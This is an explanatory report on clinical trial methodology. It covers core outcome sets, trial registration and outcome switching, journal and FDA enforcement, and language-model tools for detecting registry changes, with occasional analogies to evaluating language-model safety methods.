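A list of outcomes is not enough, because trials can measure the same outcome with different scales. *Achieving consensus over the assessment of clinical signs in eczema trials* (Thomas, Schmitt and colleagues, 2015) reports that researchers had 16 scales for one outcome, the visible signs of eczema. Reviews identified only two as valid and reliable, the Eczema Area and Severity Index (EASI) and SCORAD. At a meeting in 2013, 90% of delegates chose EASI. According to *Health Outcome Measures in Atopic Dermatitis*, only 63 of 382 eczema trials from 1985 to 2010 (16%) had used EASI, yet it was the second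 most common scale. Unlike EASI, SCORAD includes itching and sleep loss.

The same international group settled its four core outcomes for eczema by 2011, but it did not agree on the remaining instruments, for quality of life and long-term control, until 2019, as *Recommended core outcome instruments for health‐related quality of life* reports. Even then, it allowed either of two instruments for long-term control. Some groups have made less progress. *‘What’ and ‘How’ to Measure in Allergy and Clinical Immunology*, a review of allergy research by Demidova, Kiknavelidze and colleagues (2026), lists a core outcome set for childhood asthma with no agreed instruments, and one for moderate-to-severe asthma that suggests seven questionnaires for quality of life.

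Judges and scales that researchers build themselves are a particular concern. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* cites a review of 300 schizophrenia trials, in which positive results were more likely when researchers used unpublished, unvalidated scales. This is a reason for caution when the inventors of a safety method also build the judge that scores it, although the association doesn't prove that the scales caused the positive results. Beyer and colleagues note that there can be good reasons to train a new judge, such as known failures in existing ones.

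The COSMIN guideline also calls for evidence that an instrument works in the patients a trial will study. For a language model, the equivalent is evidence that a judge works on replies produced with the intervention in place. A judge validated on ordinary replies might misjudge a reply that begins with a refusal, stops and then starts again.

Prinsen and colleagues recommend one instrument per outcome, whereas Beyer and colleagues recommend several judges. Researchers could follow both by reporting results from one shared judge, so that studies are comparable, and adding a second to see whether the conclusion changes. If Afrasyab had used only GPT-5.4-nano as the judge, others could still have compared their results with the 24.7-point gain, but would not have known that the gain was about half as large with another judge.

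## What trial registration changed in medicine

Agreed outcomes and instruments make studies comparable, but readers also need a dated plan to tell whether a team dropped an outcome after seeing the results. Since the mid-2000s, leading medical journals and US law have required investigators to post the main points of such a plan in a public registry. Registration has made outcome switching (reporting different outcomes from those named in advance, without saying so) much easier to detect. Outcome switching is still common, though, and it is hard to tell how much more reliable registration has made published results.

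### How registration works

ClinicalTrials.gov, the main US registry, began with a 1997 law that covered trials for serious or life-threatening diseases. Compliance was incomplete, and several companies later faced criticism for withholding bad results. *Beyond Trial Registration* (Sim and Detmer, 2005) gives the example of GlaxoSmithKline, which in 2004 settled a lawsuit over suppressed trial results that showed its antidepressant paroxetine increased suicidal thoughts in children.

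In 2005, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors made registration a condition of publication in its member journals. *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?* describes the rule, which requires investigators to register a trial before they enrol the first participant. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) identify this rule as the key driver of registration.

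A 2007 US law added legal duties, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the country's medicines regulator, enforces. Investigators must register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first participant and usually have to post summary results within a year of the trial's primary completion date, as the FDA (2024) explains in a letter to campaigners. Registering on the twentieth day therefore meets the legal deadline but not the journals' one. The law covers many trials of drugs and medical devices, but not the earliest-phase drug trials or studies of behavioural treatments.

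A registry entry gives the trial's purpose, design, eligibility criteria, locations and outcomes. In *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration*, Ying, Ninan and colleagues (2026) explain that investigators list each outcome as primary, secondary or other and should define it completely, including any cutoff and the time points. Registry staff check the entry by hand before posting it.

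Entries can still be vague. One trial in the paper registered the share of patients whose spinal disease had not progressed on X-rays by week 104, but the entry gave no cutoff for progression. With an entry like that, investigators could choose the cutoff after seeing the scores.

Investigators can edit a registry entry at any time, but ClinicalTrials.gov keeps every earlier version. To check a trial, a reader compares the outcomes in the last version from before the trial began with those in the published paper. The reader notes any outcomes that are missing or added, and looks for an explanation of the differences.

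Checking only a trial's current registry entry would miss many changes. *Completeness and changes in data reporting pharmacological interventions to treat COVID-19* examined 122 trials and found 87 changes to primary outcomes between the first and last versions of the registry entries, but only 9 between the last version and the published paper.

### How often papers depart from the plan

In 2004, Chan and colleagues compared trial papers with their protocols, the detailed plans that investigators write for their own use and for ethics committees. Protocols are not always public, but registries let anyone make a similar comparison.

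In 2009, Mathieu and colleagues compared the primary outcomes in trial registrations with those in the published papers. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, a review by Prieto, Ucci and colleagues (2026), reports that they found a different primary outcome in the papers from 46 of 147 adequately registered trials (31%). They could assess the direction of the change in 23 cases, and in 19 of those it favoured a statistically significant result.

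Later work found a similar rate of switching but a less consistent direction. Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review of 27 studies in which the median share of trials with a changed primary outcome was also 31%. Eight of those studies looked at direction, and switching favoured significant results in half of the trials. The reviewers thought this was an underestimate because they often had no access to everything the investigators had measured. Prieto and colleagues describe another study, of 180 trials in high-impact journals, in which 54 of 82 assessable discrepancies (66%) favoured significant results.

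Changing an outcome can make a large difference to a trial's result. Prieto and colleagues cite a reanalysis of one trial with eight definitions of bleeding. The treatment cut the odds of bleeding by 77% under one definition and by 6%, which could easily be chance, under another. The reanalysis showed that the original investigators could easily have picked a favourable definition, but not that they had done so. A 2019 study of 389 trials found larger treatment effects in those whose registered primary outcome had changed. Selective reporting would produce this pattern, although the two groups of trials may have differed in other ways.

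Leaving out details has a similar effect. In the evidence Prieto and colleagues review, the odds of full reporting were 2.2 to 4.7 times higher for significant outcomes than for non-significant ones. At those ratios, investigators who fully reported half of their non-significant outcomes would fully report about 69% to 82% of their significant ones.

These distortions carry over into reviews that pool trials. *Developing core outcome sets for clinical trials* (Williamson, Altman and colleagues, 2012) cites the ORBIT study, which found that outcome reporting bias affected the conclusions of a substantial proportion of Cochrane reviews, a leading series of medical evidence reviews. The paper recommends core outcome sets partly for this reason.

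### Five leading journals and their editors

In the COMPare project, Goldacre and colleagues tested whether journals would correct misreported trial outcomes. They checked every trial that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. All five journals were publicly listed as endorsing the CONSORT reporting guideline, which requires authors to report every planned outcome and explain any change.

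The team looked first for a protocol from before the trial and used the registry entry if it found none. It counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the paper disclosed the change. When it found undisclosed discrepancies, it sent the journal a short letter for publication.

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Trials needing a letter | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
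| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 4 of 9 (44%) | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 1 of 4 (25%) | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 18 of 22 (82%) | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 24 of 34 (71%) | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 27 of 28 (96%) | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 67 | 74 of 97 (76%) | 58 (87%) | 23 (40%) |

The *New England Journal of Medicine* did best on primary outcomes, but its papers correctly reported only 47% of planned secondary outcomes, so nearly all of its trials needed a letter. The *BMJ* and *Annals* figures come from too few trials to rank those journals. Across all five journals, papers added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without disclosing that they were new.

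The 87% figure is the share of trials that required a letter, and one missing secondary outcome was enough to require one. It doesn't mean that 87% of trials were biased, because the team did not judge motives or whether the changes affected the trials' conclusions. In 13 trials (19%), a planned primary outcome was missing from the paper. Goldacre and colleagues compare this with the earlier median of 31% and suggest that their rate is lower. But the 31% includes every kind of discrepancy in a primary outcome, such as a changed time point, so the comparison is weak evidence that reporting had improved.

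Several editors rejected the standard COMPare applied. The *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that it did not require authors to follow CONSORT and that it lacked space for every outcome. The space argument is hard to accept when papers add so many unplanned outcomes. The journal also said that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, but this took COMPare's trained researchers one to seven hours per trial. *JAMA* considered inaccurate registry entries mainly a matter for the people who run the registries.

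The *Annals* editors argued more convincingly that registry entries are often vague or out of date, and that investigators sometimes have good reasons to change a plan. Data from Ying, Ninan and colleagues support the point about vagueness, since human raters judged only 12.8% of the outcomes in pre-trial entries to be completely defined. However, CONSORT allows changes to the plan as long as the paper discloses them. The editors preferred protocols to registries, but none of the five *Annals* trials had a public protocol from before the trial began.

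The letters had a few visible effects. The *BMJ* issued a formal correction for one trial. In April 2016, *Annals* began requiring authors to submit protocols for publication, though it told journalists it had already planned the change. Goldacre and colleagues had hoped to keep checking new trials but stopped because of the workload and because journals rejected most of the letters.

### Tracking changes with language models

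Language models have made these checks much less work. *Detection and Monitoring of Outcome Reporting Changes Using a Large Language Model* (Bulovic, Wunnava and colleagues) used GPT-4o to check the registry entries of 27,227 trials of FDA-regulated drugs that began between 2008 and 2022, comparing each trial's primary outcomes at the start with those in the final record. The model found a meaningful change in 11,078 (40.7%).

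| Type of change | Share of trials | Model's F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Substantially modified an outcome | 33.4% | 0.67 |
| Added an outcome | 14.1% | 0.88 |
| Removed an outcome | 11.5% | 0.81 |

The F1 score accounts for both missed changes and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. Bulovic and colleagues calculated it from 100 hand-labelled records. The model was least accurate on modifications, the most common type of change, so the overall figure of 40.7% is approximate.

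Industry-funded trials changed their primary outcomes more often than other trials (47.7% against 32.9%). The comparison covers changes in the registry, not in the published papers, so it doesn't show that companies report less honestly. A company that updates its entry whenever the plan changes would look worse than a university that never updates its entry.

Ying and colleagues built a more detailed system and tested it on 150 completed trials. It used three OpenAI models to define each outcome, match the earlier and later versions, and compare them. Checked against human raters, it found 96.1% of the outcomes that had disappeared and 97.9% of those that investigators had added. The raters saw one model's answers while rating, which may have inflated the agreement.

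Human raters found that 19.7% of the 1,032 outcomes registered before the trials began were missing from the latest version of the entries. Of the 1,260 outcomes in the latest version, 34.2% were new, 55.2% differed from the original and 10.6% were unchanged. These figures include secondary outcomes, so they are not comparable with Bulovic and colleagues' 40.7%. The team selected only trials that had posted results, a protocol and an analysis plan. Trials that posted less may have worse records.

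Many of the changes filled gaps instead of replacing one plan with another. The most common was to state whether a result would be continuous or categorical when the original entry had not. The system can't determine whether a change was justified, or whether investigators made it before seeing any data. Ying and colleagues therefore recommend using it to flag changes for people to review.

GPT-4o took an average of 96 seconds and cost about $0.30 per trial. At that price, checking as many trials as Bulovic and colleagues did would cost about $8,000. Such a system could also warn investigators about a vague outcome before the trial begins, while they can still fix it. Both systems compare versions of a registry entry, so they do not yet solve COMPare's problem of comparing an entry with a journal article, where the outcomes may be scattered across text and tables.

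### Did registration change the results?

The best-known evidence that trial registration made a difference comes from Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*. They examined 55 large trials funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government agency. Each trial tested a drug or dietary supplement for heart and circulatory disease and cost more than $500,000 a year.

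| Result on the primary outcome | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 17 of 30 (57%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 of 30 | 22 of 25 |
| Significant harm | 1 of 30 | 1 of 25 |

Investigators registered all of the later trials before publishing the results, and none of the earlier ones. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0005), but other things also changed around 2000.

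A more direct clue is that investigators in 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular outcome other than the primary one. If they had been free to present that outcome as the main result, they could have claimed success in 12 to 14 of the trials (48% to 56%), depending on whether the 12 include the two that succeeded on their primary outcome. That is close to the 57% from before 2000, but it is an upper limit because it assumes that every team would have switched outcomes.

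Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. The comparisons were no tougher in the later trials, 64% of which used a placebo, compared with 60% of the earlier ones. Of the 25 later trials, 23 had some industry support, but industry influence should have led to more favorable results. They could not rule out that ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less room for a new treatment to help. The NHLBI had also become directly involved in running most of its large trials, which may have made them more rigorous in other ways.

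A shift to outcomes that are harder to improve does not seem to explain all of the fall. Many of the earlier trials measured blood pressure, artery narrowing or other intermediate signs, while most of the later ones counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events. But in a rough sorting of Kaplan and Irvin's list by outcome, about 7 of the 14 earlier trials that measured deaths or clinical events showed a benefit, compared with 1 of the 21 later ones.

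The timing of registration is a more serious problem for the causal claim. Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if it was entered in the registry before publication, even if the trial had already begun. Twelve of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before the 1997 law that created the registry. Registration could have held those investigators to an outcome before they published, but it probably did not influence how they designed their trials.

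Null results are also common in very large trials generally. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* analysed 120 mega-trials and found a significant benefit on the primary outcome in 33 (28%). The mega-trials' results tended to be less favourable than those of earlier, smaller trials. If the later heart trials were bigger than the earlier ones, size could explain part of the fall.

Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the change. In their data, every trial before 2000 was unregistered and every trial after it was registered, so they can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes over the same period. Comparing registered and unregistered trials from the same years would be a stronger test, though teams that chose to register might have been more careful anyway.

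If registration worked by stopping outcome switching, switching should have become rarer, but the evidence that it did is mixed. Bulovic and colleagues found that changes to registered primary outcomes declined over time, but trials that began in 2022 had had less time for changes than those that began in 2008. Goldacre and colleagues found little sign of a strong overall improvement in published papers, even though the papers they sampled appeared ten years after the journals' rule. Registration may still have discouraged the most blatant switches while leaving many others in place.

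### What happens when someone enforces the rules

Journals made registration nearly universal by refusing to consider unregistered trials, but many editors have not insisted that papers match their registry entries. US law doesn't require a match either. Switching outcomes in a journal article is not among the violations listed on the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page, which are failing to register, failing to submit required information to the registry, and knowingly submitting false information.

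For the duties the law does cover, the FDA first sends a warning called a pre-notice, then reviews the trial again about 30 days later. If it finds a violation, it issues a public notice of noncompliance. Anyone who has not corrected the problem within another 30 days can face fines of up to $10,000 a day, according to the FDA. The National Institutes of Health, which funds much US medical research, can withhold grants.

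The FDA has rarely taken the later steps in this process. Its public list contained eight notices in July 2026, and Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, reports two more letters in October. TranspariMED, a group that campaigns for companies and universities to publish trial results, reports in *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* that the agency had not imposed any fines. In its 2024 letter, the FDA explained that it must prove each violation to impose a fine, and that fines can lead to long hearings and appeals.

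Compliance remains far from complete. The FDA announced in 2026 that 29.6% of the trials highly likely to fall under the law had no results in the registry. TranspariMED cites an independent tracker's figure of 21.5%. The two figures may differ because outsiders can't always tell which trials the law covers; the FDA itself has to consult confidential files to decide. *Key Finding* (Pkhakadze, 2026) reports that only 48% of trials in Europe had posted results within the legal time limit. Regulators there plan stricter enforcement. These figures don't show which system works better, because the European one counts results posted on time and the American ones count trials with no results at all.

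A trial with no results in a registry may still have results in a journal. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials completed between 2014 and 2017. Only 46% had results in a registry, but 69% had results in a journal article.

Enforcement seems to work when regulators try it. By December 2023 the FDA had issued five notices of noncompliance, and the recipients had resolved all five. The agency describes its pre-notices as very effective, and UAEM, a campaign group that has pressed it to issue fines, calls the public notices highly successful. However, the FDA chooses which trials to pursue, and nobody has compared those trials with similar ones that received no warning.

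Reporting can be very poor where the law does not require it. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found in October 2020 that about 90% of these universities' overdue or reported trials had no results on the US registry. Nearly all of the trials without results fell outside US and European legal reporting requirements. The FDA's figure of 29.6% is far lower, but the gap is not a clean measure of the law's effect, because companies run many of the trials under US law and often have staff for reporting results, and the British universities may have published their results elsewhere.

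Companies also tend to meet their research commitments when the regulator has continuing power over their products. RAPS's *Study*, a July 2026 news report from a society for regulatory professionals, describes research on studies that the FDA required, or companies promised, when a drug was approved. Companies completed these studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs and published most of the results. They already had a drug on the market, so they had more to lose than a university team whose trial had failed.

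A larger test of gentle enforcement began on 30 March 2026, when the FDA messaged more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that appeared to lack required results. Critics told the *New York Times* that the effort might be mainly symbolic and that the agency should impose fines. TranspariMED expects the messages to prompt the release of hundreds of missing results, and plans to obtain the list of recipients and check how many comply.

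## How core outcome sets are made and whether trials use them

Registration commits investigators to the outcomes they chose, but two trials of the same drug can register different outcomes, follow their plans exactly, and leave a reviewer with no shared outcome to pool. Core outcome sets address this problem. In rheumatoid arthritis, where the approach is best established, about 80% of recent drug trials measure the whole set, but far fewer trials do so in most other areas that researchers have checked.

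### From rheumatology to COMET

An early attempt at a core outcome set came in the 1970s, when more than 30 representatives of groups running cancer trials met. The World Health Organization (WHO) published the result as a handbook of the minimum data each trial should collect. Williamson and colleagues describe this history in *The COMET Handbook* and consider OMERACT's work in rheumatology the most notable since then.

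OMERACT, which held its first conference in Maastricht in 1992, grew out of a conversation between two researchers who compared European and North American rheumatoid arthritis trials and noticed that they used different endpoints. *Outcome measures in rheumatoid arthritis randomised trials over the last 50 years* (Kirkham, Boers and colleagues, 2013) describes other faults in the usual measures. They rarely included anything that patients reported themselves, some barely changed when a patient's condition did, and others duplicated one another.

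In 1994, the WHO and an international league of rheumatology associations ratified a core set for drug trials in rheumatoid arthritis. It has seven outcomes:

- tender joints
- swollen joints
- pain
- the physician's overall assessment
- the patient's overall assessment
- physical disability
- acute phase reactants (blood markers of inflammation)

Trials that last at least a year should also measure joint damage on X-rays.

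OMERACT did not involve patients in its early work. At its 2002 workshop on patients' perspective, fatigue emerged as a major outcome missing from the set. OMERACT later recommended measuring fatigue, but by 2013 neither the American nor the European rheumatology organisation had ratified a change to the set. In Kirkham and colleagues' sample, only 4 of the 19 trials published from 2007 onwards reported fatigue.

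COMET began in January 2010, at a meeting in Liverpool of more than 110 people, including patients, trialists, journal editors and regulators. According to the COMET Initiative's *History* page, the five most accessed Cochrane reviews of 2009, and the most cited one, had all reported problems with the outcomes in the trials they covered. COMET opened its public database in 2011 so that trialists could find existing sets and developers could avoid duplicating them. *A systematic review finds Core Outcome Set uptake varies widely* (Hughes, Clarke and Williamson, 2021) reports that 364 sets had been published by the end of 2018.

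### How developers build a set

Kirkham, Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Core Outcome Set-STAndards for Development*, give 11 minimum standards for the process, known as COS-STAD.

| Part of the process | Minimum standards |
|---|---|
| Scope | Specify (1) the research or practice setting, (2) the health condition, (3) the population and (4) the interventions |
| People | Involve (5) those who will use the set in research, (6) healthcare professionals and (7) patients or their representatives |
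| Consensus | (8) Consider outcomes that reflect all these groups' views; (9) fix the scoring method and the definition of consensus in advance; (10) fix the rules for including, dropping and adding outcomes in advance; (11) use unambiguous wording |

Developers first choose the set's scope. A set might cover all cancers or only advanced prostate cancer, and every treatment or only surgery. COS-STAD requires developers to state the scope but doesn't recommend a broad or narrow one. Developers of a set for language-model safety would also have to choose, for instance, whether to cover every inference-time intervention or only filters.

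Developers then collect candidate outcomes from published trials. These mostly show what researchers already measure, so developers may also interview patients or review earlier studies of patients' opinions.

The next step is usually a Delphi study. Working separately, participants rate the importance of each outcome, see how others rated it, and rate it again. The COS-STAD team used this method to choose its standards, starting with 16 candidates. Participants scored each from 1 (not important) to 9 (critically important), and their suggestions added four more. In the second round, each person saw their earlier score alongside the spread of scores in every group. A standard passed if at least 70% of the voters in each group scored it between 7 and 9.

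The people who completed both rounds were 103 developers of core sets, 83 users such as trialists and systematic reviewers, 36 journal editors and 11 patient representatives. Requiring 70% of every group to score a standard 7 or higher gave even the smallest group a veto. A standard failed if four of the 11 patient representatives scored it below 7, even if all 222 other participants gave it a 9. Under a single 70% threshold for the whole panel, the patient representatives would have had less than 5% of the vote. Because the voting rule can decide what goes into a set, it should be fixed before anyone sees the scores. A lax rule also tends to produce a list too long to be a core set, while a strict one can exclude outcomes that matter.

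Eight of the 20 standards passed. The project's management group then discussed the other 12 and added three. Kirkham and colleagues acknowledge that this group included no patient representatives. Developers of core sets often settle borderline outcomes at a final meeting, where patients and professionals can debate them in person.

Even with clear rules, someone may have to decide whose opinion counts more. *Assessing 5-year follow-up of core outcome set uptake* (Shorey, Williamson and Dodd, 2025) gives an example from a set for hidradenitis suppurativa, a painful skin disease. Patients voted to include "symptoms" as an outcome, but healthcare professionals did not. The steering committee sided with the patients because patients report symptoms themselves, but it recommended measuring symptoms case by case.

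Once developers have agreed on the outcomes, they choose an instrument for each.

### The rheumatoid arthritis set in use

Kirkham, Boers and colleagues examined 350 trials from Cochrane reviews to find out whether the 1994 set changed what trials measured. The table shows how many trials lasting less than a year reported all seven outcomes.

| Treatment | Published up to 1994 | Published after 1994 |
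|---|---|---|
| Disease-modifying drugs | 9 of 33 (27%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| Symptom-modifying drugs | 2 of 50 (4%) | 5 of 17 (29%) |
| Biologics | – | 26 of 28 (93%) |
| Alternative therapies | 2 of 13 (15%) | 7 of 8 (88%) |
| Diet | 1 of 5 (20%) | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| Rehabilitation | 0 of 47 | 1 of 27 (4%) |

Across all the shorter drug trials, full reporting rose from 14% to 74%. Some of that rise comes from biologics, a newer class that had no trials in the earlier period. Without them, the later figure is 59%. But reporting also rose within disease-modifying drugs, which the change in the mix of drugs can't explain. The average number of clinical outcomes per trial had stayed at six or seven since 1990, so trials weren't simply measuring more of everything.

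Longer trials reported the full set less often because they also had to measure joint damage. Only 9 of 17 long trials of disease-modifying drugs and 7 of 11 long trials of biologics reported all eight outcomes, and seven long drug trials fell short because they had no X-ray results. Trialists' replies suggested that the reason was the cost of taking X-rays and reading them reliably. One expensive outcome can therefore lower the use of a whole set. Testing against attackers who adapt to a defence might have that effect in a set for language-model safety.

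Kirkham and colleagues also wrote to the investigators of the later drug trials, and half of those they could reach replied. Of the 25 who had reported the full set, 24 had known about it when they designed the trial, and 21 of those said it had influenced their choice of outcomes. Of the 13 who had not reported the full set, nine had not heard of it when they designed the trial.

Use continued to rise, from 60–70% in 2009 to over 80% by 2016, with no decline up to 2018, according to the COMET Initiative's *COS Uptake* page. The 2016 figure comes from *A methodological approach for assessing the uptake of core outcome sets*, which covered 273 drug trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov. Registry entries alone gave an estimate of 77%, close to the 81% found after also checking results and publications. Researchers can therefore monitor whether trials use a core set with much less work by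 checking only the registry.

### Use in other areas

Hughes, Clarke and Williamson looked for every study that had checked whether trials or systematic reviews used a particular core set. They started from 337 sets and found 26 studies, which covered only 17 of the sets (5%). More than half of the studies were about rheumatology, and none were about cancer, which has more core sets than any other area. The table shows some of their results.

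| Condition | Trials | Period | Measured the full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rheumatoid arthritis | 143 | 2002–2016 | 81% |
| Psoriatic arthritis | 22 | 2010–2015 | 59% |
| Psoriatic arthritis | 17 | 2006–2010 | 24% |
| Hip or knee osteoarthritis | 382 | 1997–2017 | 45% |
| Eczema | 177 | 2005–2018 | 25% |
| Fall prevention | 34 | 2005–2015 | 3% |
| Chronic gout | 30 | up to 2013 | 0% |

The highest rate in the review was 82%, from a study of 50 rheumatoid arthritis trials between 2005 and 2007. That study excluded trials with no patient-reported outcome, which would tend to raise the rate, but two larger studies, of 143 and 197 rheumatoid arthritis trials, found nearly the same rate.

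Some of the low rates understate uptake because the studies included trials that began before the set existed. A single-outcome set for spinal cord injury had an uptake rate of 3%, but the trials went back to 1946 and the set dates from 2007. Similarly, *Effects of Interprofessional Collaborative Practice in Older Adults’ Hip Fractures Care*, a systematic review, found inconsistent use of the core set for hip fracture, but 46% of its trials were older than the set.

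Requiring a trial to measure every core outcome is also a strict test. In the earlier psoriatic arthritis study, between 47% and 77% of trials measured each of the six outcomes, but only 24% measured all six. Reviewers pool one outcome at a time, so a trial that omits one core outcome can still contribute to the analysis of the others. It is a more serious problem when almost no trials measure an outcome. Among 156 trials of opioids for chronic pain, about 154 (99%) measured pain and could be pooled on that outcome, but only about 11 (7%) measured how patients got on with other people.

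Trials in prestigious journals do not seem to use core outcome sets more often. Matvienko-Sikar, Avery and colleagues (2022), in *Use of core outcome sets was low in clinical trials*, checked 95 trials published between October 2019 and March 2020 in the same five journals as the COMPare project. In 93 trials (98%), the investigators did not report using a core outcome set. The other two used part of one and mentioned it only in the protocol or registry entry.

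The 98% figure overstates how negligent trialists were, because a relevant set had existed in time for only 31 of the 93 trials. Some of those had more than one relevant set, so there were 39 pairings of a trial with a set. In nine pairings (23%), the trial covered every core outcome anyway, counting partial matches. Every trial covered at least one core outcome.

A more recent study by Shorey and colleagues examined whether later trials used two core outcome sets from 2018. Of 19 trials in hidradenitis suppurativa, 12 (63%) planned to measure all six outcomes. None of 24 trials in bronchiectasis, a lung disease, planned to measure all 18 outcomes in its set, and only one planned to measure the five its developers had prioritized. These figures come from registry entries, so they show what investigators intended to measure, not what they reported.

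Eighteen outcomes are a lot for a trial to measure, but the length of the list can't be the whole explanation, because the short list of five did almost as badly. Hughes, Clarke and Williamson found no relationship between the size of a set and its use. Unlike bronchiectasis, the skin disease also had an international group working on instruments for each outcome. Two diseases are too few to show which difference mattered.

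### Regulators, funders and journals

The American and European drug regulators endorsed the rheumatoid arthritis set in 1996 and 1998, and its use began to rise soon afterwards. Companies that want a drug approved have a strong reason to measure what the regulator asks for. Consistent with this, Kirkham, Bracken and colleagues (2019) found that industry-funded trials were more likely to use core outcome sets (*Industry funding was associated with increased use of core outcome sets*).

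The evidence is only suggestive. The organisations that ratified the set also informed the regulators' guidance, so trialists were getting the same advice from several sources. Endorsement may also work only when regulators agree. For hip and knee osteoarthritis, where regulators' recommendations were inconsistent, 45% of trials measured the full core set, and that share fell over time.

A research funder has less power than a regulator, but it sees a trial's plan early enough to change it. In January 2012, a large British funding programme began telling applicants to include established core outcomes unless they had a good reason not to, and directed them to COMET's website. Hughes, Kirkham and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the impact of a research funder's recommendation*, examined the 95 applications submitted over the next four years on topics the researchers chose themselves. Nine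 mentioned searching the COMET database. About half of the applicants completed a survey, which identified eight more who had searched it and others who had looked elsewhere, bringing the total who had looked for core outcomes to 36 (38%).

A published core set was available for 24 of the applications, and seven of these (29%) used it. Hughes and colleagues conclude that a funder can influence the use of core sets. This is plausible, but they had no applications from before 2012 to compare, so the study can't show how much difference the recommendation made. All 47 survey respondents had consulted the guidance, but 11 still did not look for a core set, which shows that advice alone has limits. Hughes and colleagues suggest that the funder's staff or board could run the search themselves.

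Journals could also ask authors to use a relevant core set or explain why they did not, as Matvienko-Sikar and colleagues propose. Reporting guidelines have moved a little in this direction. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* adds items from an earlier extension on outcomes and aligns its wording with SPIRIT, the matching guideline for trial protocols. Authors should also describe how patients or the public took part in the trial, and *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* gives the choice of outcomes as an example. However, a reporting guideline is used after the trial has ended, when it is too late to measure anything new. The COMPare project also showed that journals may endorse CONSORT without enforcing it.

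### Why trialists don't use them

Hughes, Williamson and Young (2022) interviewed 13 chief investigators of British trials for which a core set was available (*In-depth qualitative interviews identified barriers and facilitators*). Seven had used the whole set, three had used part of it and three had used none of it. All but one already knew about core outcome sets, but they may be better informed than most trialists because their funder recommends the sets and COMET is active in Britain.

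Investigators repeatedly worried that a core set would burden patients by lengthening questionnaires they already found repetitive. They were less concerned when the data came from medical records. Tests of language models don't burden patients, but measuring extra outcomes would still take researchers' time and use their computing budgets.

Other objections were about ownership. Investigators who had developed their own measures might resent a set that omitted those measures, and some specialists felt that outsiders had written the set for their field. One investigator insisted on "the right to pick and choose" among the outcomes, while another thought trialists had something of a moral obligation to include the recommended outcomes even when they preferred others. Investigators also feared that sets would become outdated, and one asked who had the authority to declare a set obsolete. Several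 wanted the sets to specify measurement instruments as well as outcomes.

Matvienko-Sikar and colleagues got similar answers from 31 of the trialists in their sample. The most common barrier was that researchers prefer to choose their own outcomes (68%), followed by poor knowledge of which sets exist (61%). Half of the 30 who had not reported using a core set said they had looked for one, but only four had tried the COMET database.

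### Overlapping sets, uneven quality and the choice of panel

Core sets can reproduce the inconsistency they are meant to remove. Kirkham, Davis and colleagues point out that childhood asthma has at least four core set projects, each with slightly different outcomes. Two trials could each follow a core set and still measure different things. Cochrane editors have also found it difficult to decide whether a given set applies to a given review. *Assessing the relevance and uptake of core outcome sets* (Williamson, de Ávila Oliveira and colleagues, 2020) reports that 28 of 36 editors mentioned problems of scope, up from 21 of 42 in 2012.

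Kirkham, Davis and colleagues would rather see researchers improve existing sets than start new ones, for example by consulting patients about a set that professionals wrote without them. A guest column in Clinical Leader (2023), a trade publication, calls for research on how to get sets into use instead of more new sets. COMET accepts that developing sets that nobody uses would waste research effort.

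Core outcome sets also vary in quality. Kirkham, Davis and colleagues concede that few published sets would meet all 11 of their standards. The rheumatoid arthritis set would fail at least one, because patients didn't help make it, yet trialists use it more than any other set in the 2021 review. Wide use is therefore weak evidence that a set contains the right outcomes. Following good procedure doesn't guarantee that trialists will use a set, either. The bronchiectasis set involved patients, but its 18 outcomes include shortness of breath twice, as a symptom and as an adverse effect.

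A set also depends on who takes part. The late discovery of fatigue shows what a panel of professionals can overlook. A panel on language-model safety made up only of people who build safeguards might underrate how much wrongful refusals matter to ordinary users. In medicine, most participants have come from North America and Europe, and there is growing concern that the resulting sets suit poorer countries less well. Developers have done more to include patients than to broaden geographic representation. Hughes, Clarke and Williamson cite a 2017 survey in which 94% of responding developers with a set in progress had included patients. The COS-STAD team invited people from global lists but did not record where its participants lived.

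### Whether core sets improve pooled results

The main argument for core outcome sets, made in *Core outcome sets and systematic reviews* (Clarke and Williamson, 2016), is that reviewers could combine more trials. The logic is sound, but there is little direct evidence that core sets improve pooled results.

Much of the support for core outcome sets is expert opinion. Kirkham, Gargon and colleagues (2013), in *Can a core outcome set improve the quality of systematic reviews?*, asked the editors who coordinate Cochrane's review groups about the advantages of standard outcomes. In that survey, done in 2012, 39 of 40 editors named a benefit for systematic reviews, as did 27 of 32 in 2019. Only six editors in 2012 and one in 2019 mentioned a reduction in outcome reporting bias, though it is one of the main reasons developers give for core sets.

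Trials still report inconsistent outcomes. Williamson and colleagues found that 40 of the first 100 Cochrane reviews of 2019 described this as a problem. A relevant core set had been available for 34 of the 100, and seven referred to one when choosing their outcomes. One review noted that trials were still reporting inconsistent outcomes even though a core set existed. Many of the trials probably predated the core sets or didn't use them, so these findings don't show that core sets fail.

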